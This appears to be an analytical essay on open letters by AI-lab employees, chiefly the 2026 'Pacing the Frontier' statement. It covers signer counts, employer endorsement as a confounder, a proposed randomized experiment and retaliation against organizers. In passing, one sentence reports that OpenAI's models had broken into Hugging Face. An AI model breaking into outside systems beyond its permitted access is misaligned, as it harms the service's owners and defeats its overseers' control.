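The signers offered few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo, an organizer of the group. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. McCauley later testified that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without safety review, which may be the same episode. Platformer suggested that the signers' confidentiality agreements kept them from saying more. More signers would not have solved that problem, because they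 would probably have had similar agreements.

OpenAI responded that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It published its whistleblowing policy four months later, but by then it also faced the complaint to the SEC, so the letter may not have been the reason. Its current policy still treats unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct, which falls short of the letter's fourth principle.

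### How Pacing the Frontier came about

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) went online on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then advance too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken with many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

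Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the statement. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had credited the company's researchers. The difference matters because researchers who help with a petition on their own initiative are dissenting more than those who do so for their managers.

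The website listed 1,171 signers on the first day and 1,293 by July 30, and Willison recorded 1,324 in early August. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous. All 1,134 had passed an identity check, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), which did not explain how the check worked.

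The named signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and four of its other co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines signed, as did OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

Even so, most employees did not sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relayed estimates by Andrew Trask, who divided signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind figure is too high because some of Google's signers worked in other parts of the company. By October, OpenAI had 394 signers, according to Korbak and colleagues. That is nearly 4 percent of Trask's figure for its workforce, whereas more than 95 percent of staff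 signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman.

### What followed

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies after it went online. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The government's response was mixed. *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (Ossowski, 2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed pacing with White House officials, but that President Trump opposed a slowdown. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the signers had, calling in a letter for AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). In November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) described support for pacing in Washington and San Francisco as fragile and said nobody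 knew what pacing would mean in practice.

Two commenters on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such a statement could work. One argued that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as in 2023, and that the US government was unlikely to give international bodies control over an important military technology. The other, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found these statements very useful because officials know they lack expertise, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. After four months, it is too early to tell who was right.

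### Strength in numbers or permission

One view of *Pacing the Frontier* is that employees overcame their fear by acting together. Staff of rival companies signed a warning that their own products might become uncontrollable. Of the 394 OpenAI employees who eventually signed, 330 were already on the copy of the list from the first day. The companies endorsed the statement only after it went online, so many people probably signed without knowing that their employer would approve.

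Some signers also went well beyond their employer's position. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, commented on the website that the world might soon need "an indefinite ban on AI development." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In Chwe's theory, such common knowledge makes joint action easier.

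The opposing view is that people signed because their leaders already agreed. Anthropic had called in early June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. Its employees therefore asked for no more than the company had already requested in public. Altman also talked about pacing that week. The request did not threaten either company's position, because the tools would apply to competitors too. Huxiu reported that some critics suspected leading companies of using regulation to change the rules after losing ground.

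The differences between companies mostly fit this second explanation. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed. At Meta, which employs tens of thousands of people, 62 people signed, well under 1 percent of staff. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had published an attack on doom-laden talk about AI and centralized control the same day.

Anonymity followed a similar pattern. About a third of Google's signers on the copied list withheld their names, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and under a quarter at OpenAI. Google had not endorsed the statement, so its employees may have been less sure that signing was safe. They may also have had stricter rules about public comments. Some people also hide their names to avoid online harassment rather than retaliation by an employer.

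But employers' approval can't fully explain who signed. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed by name on the day Zuckerberg criticized similar ideas, though a chief scientist is harder to punish than a junior engineer. About nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, even though their chief executive had. And Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI, so it would probably have had more signers than Meta even if neither company had taken a position.

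The statement is good evidence that many AI employees fear the speed of progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether having many signers helps employees oppose their employer, because the two companies with the most signers agreed with them.

### Mild demands and large coalitions

Organizers can attract more signers by asking for less. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of AI destroying humanity, said the statement was progress but understated the danger. He wanted it to ask for an option to "stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." Mowshowitz also preferred Soares's wording but thought the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He praised the organizers for asking for preparation instead of immediate action, for choosing "pacing" over "pause," and for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view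 of the danger.

Support for an objection also depends on its subject. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 58 percent of researchers strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

The letters therefore differ in several ways at once.

| Letter | Demand | Signers | Anonymous | Leaders' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
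| Project Maven, 2018 | Google cancels a contract and renounces warfare technology | More than 3,000 (about 4%) | Names not published | Against at first | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI weapons until 2025 |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | AI companies stop silencing and punishing critics | 13 | 6 | No company signed up | Partial changes at OpenAI, with several possible causes |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | The lab ends its military contracts | Nearly 200 (about 5%) | Names not published | Did not agree | No meaningful response by August 2024 |
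| *We Will Not Be Divided*, 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse certain military uses | Hundreds | Some | Altman said he shared the limits | OpenAI made an agreement whose limits critics disputed |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | The US government supports tools for pacing AI | 1,134 on the copied list | 267 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; Amodei signed | No agreed way of pacing by mid-November |

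Suppose a mild petition that the company supports gets 1,000 signatures and succeeds, while a demanding petition that the company opposes gets 20 and fails. The signatures may have caused the success. Or the company may have planned to agree anyway, and its support led to both the signatures and the success. Statisticians call this confounding, and comparing signature counts can't show which explanation is correct.

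*Pacing the Frontier* allows a useful comparison between companies because employees at all of them saw the same demand. Its wording can't explain differences in signing between companies, but the kind of people each company hires could. Comparing people in similar jobs, such as safety researchers at Meta and Anthropic, would reduce this problem, as would a record of when each person signed. If few OpenAI employees were signing before the company's endorsement and many signed in the hours after, the company's approval would be the likelier cause.

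An experiment would be better. The organizers of a future statement could draft a mild version and a stronger one that asks the signers' own companies to stop training larger models until an outside assessor agrees. Before any company takes a position, the organizers would show each employee one version at random and tell some employees how many colleagues had already signed. After a company endorses the statement, they would invite people who had not seen either version to sign one chosen at random.

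Suppose 20 percent of employees sign the mild version and 5 percent sign the strong one before the endorsement, and 30 percent and 6 percent do so afterward. The endorsement would then account for at most ten percentage points of support for the mild version and would barely help the strong one. If telling people about 1,000 existing signatures raised support for the strong version from 5 to 15 percent, the number of signatures would matter even without an endorsement. The organizers would have to collect real signatures rather than hypothetical answers, and tell people that they planned to publish them.

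### Protection for the people who sign

A large coalition may protect the people who sign a petition but not those who organize it. On November 1, 2018, about 20,000 Google employees, roughly a fifth of the staff, walked out over how the company had handled sexual harassment. In April 2019, two of the organizers said Google had retaliated against them. Meredith Whittaker, who had also helped lead the protest against Maven, said managers had told her to give up her outside work on AI ethics. Claire Stapleton said Google had demoted her and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer. Google denied retaliating. Both women left that year.

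Google fired four more activist employees in November 2019, accusing them of breaking its data security rules. Some had protested its work with US immigration authorities. In December 2020, the National Labor Relations Board's lawyers accused Google of illegally firing two activists, including one of the four. Google stood by its decisions. Whether or not each accusation was true, the company acted against a few people whose names it knew, even though thousands had protested with them. The decision rule predicts this when an employer can single out organizers.

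US labor law protects most private-sector workers who jointly try to improve their working conditions, but usually not an individual who complains only on their own behalf. This can give employees a reason to act together. However, the law does not cover supervisors, and a petition about dangers to the public may not count as one about working conditions, so signers of *Pacing the Frontier* could not safely have relied on this protection.

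OpenAI fired three of its signers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, about two months after the statement appeared. The company cited a "breach of trust," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Their signatures probably did not cause the dismissals, since OpenAI had endorsed the statement. But signing alongside 391 colleagues did not protect them in a dispute about something else.

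OpenAI dismissed three of the 394 signers, or about 0.8 percent. To match that rate, it would have had to dismiss about 77 of its roughly 10,000 other employees over the same period. Even that comparison would be of little use without knowing how many other safety researchers it dismissed, because safety researchers are more likely both to sign and to work with outside evaluators.

Signing a critical letter does not necessarily end a career in AI. Nanda was still at Google when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Two Anthropic employees on the 2026 list have the same names as William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter. If they are the same people, a competitor hired them after they publicly criticized the industry. That would matter to an objector who fears having to leave the field, but not to one who wants to stay at the same company and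 change its decisions.
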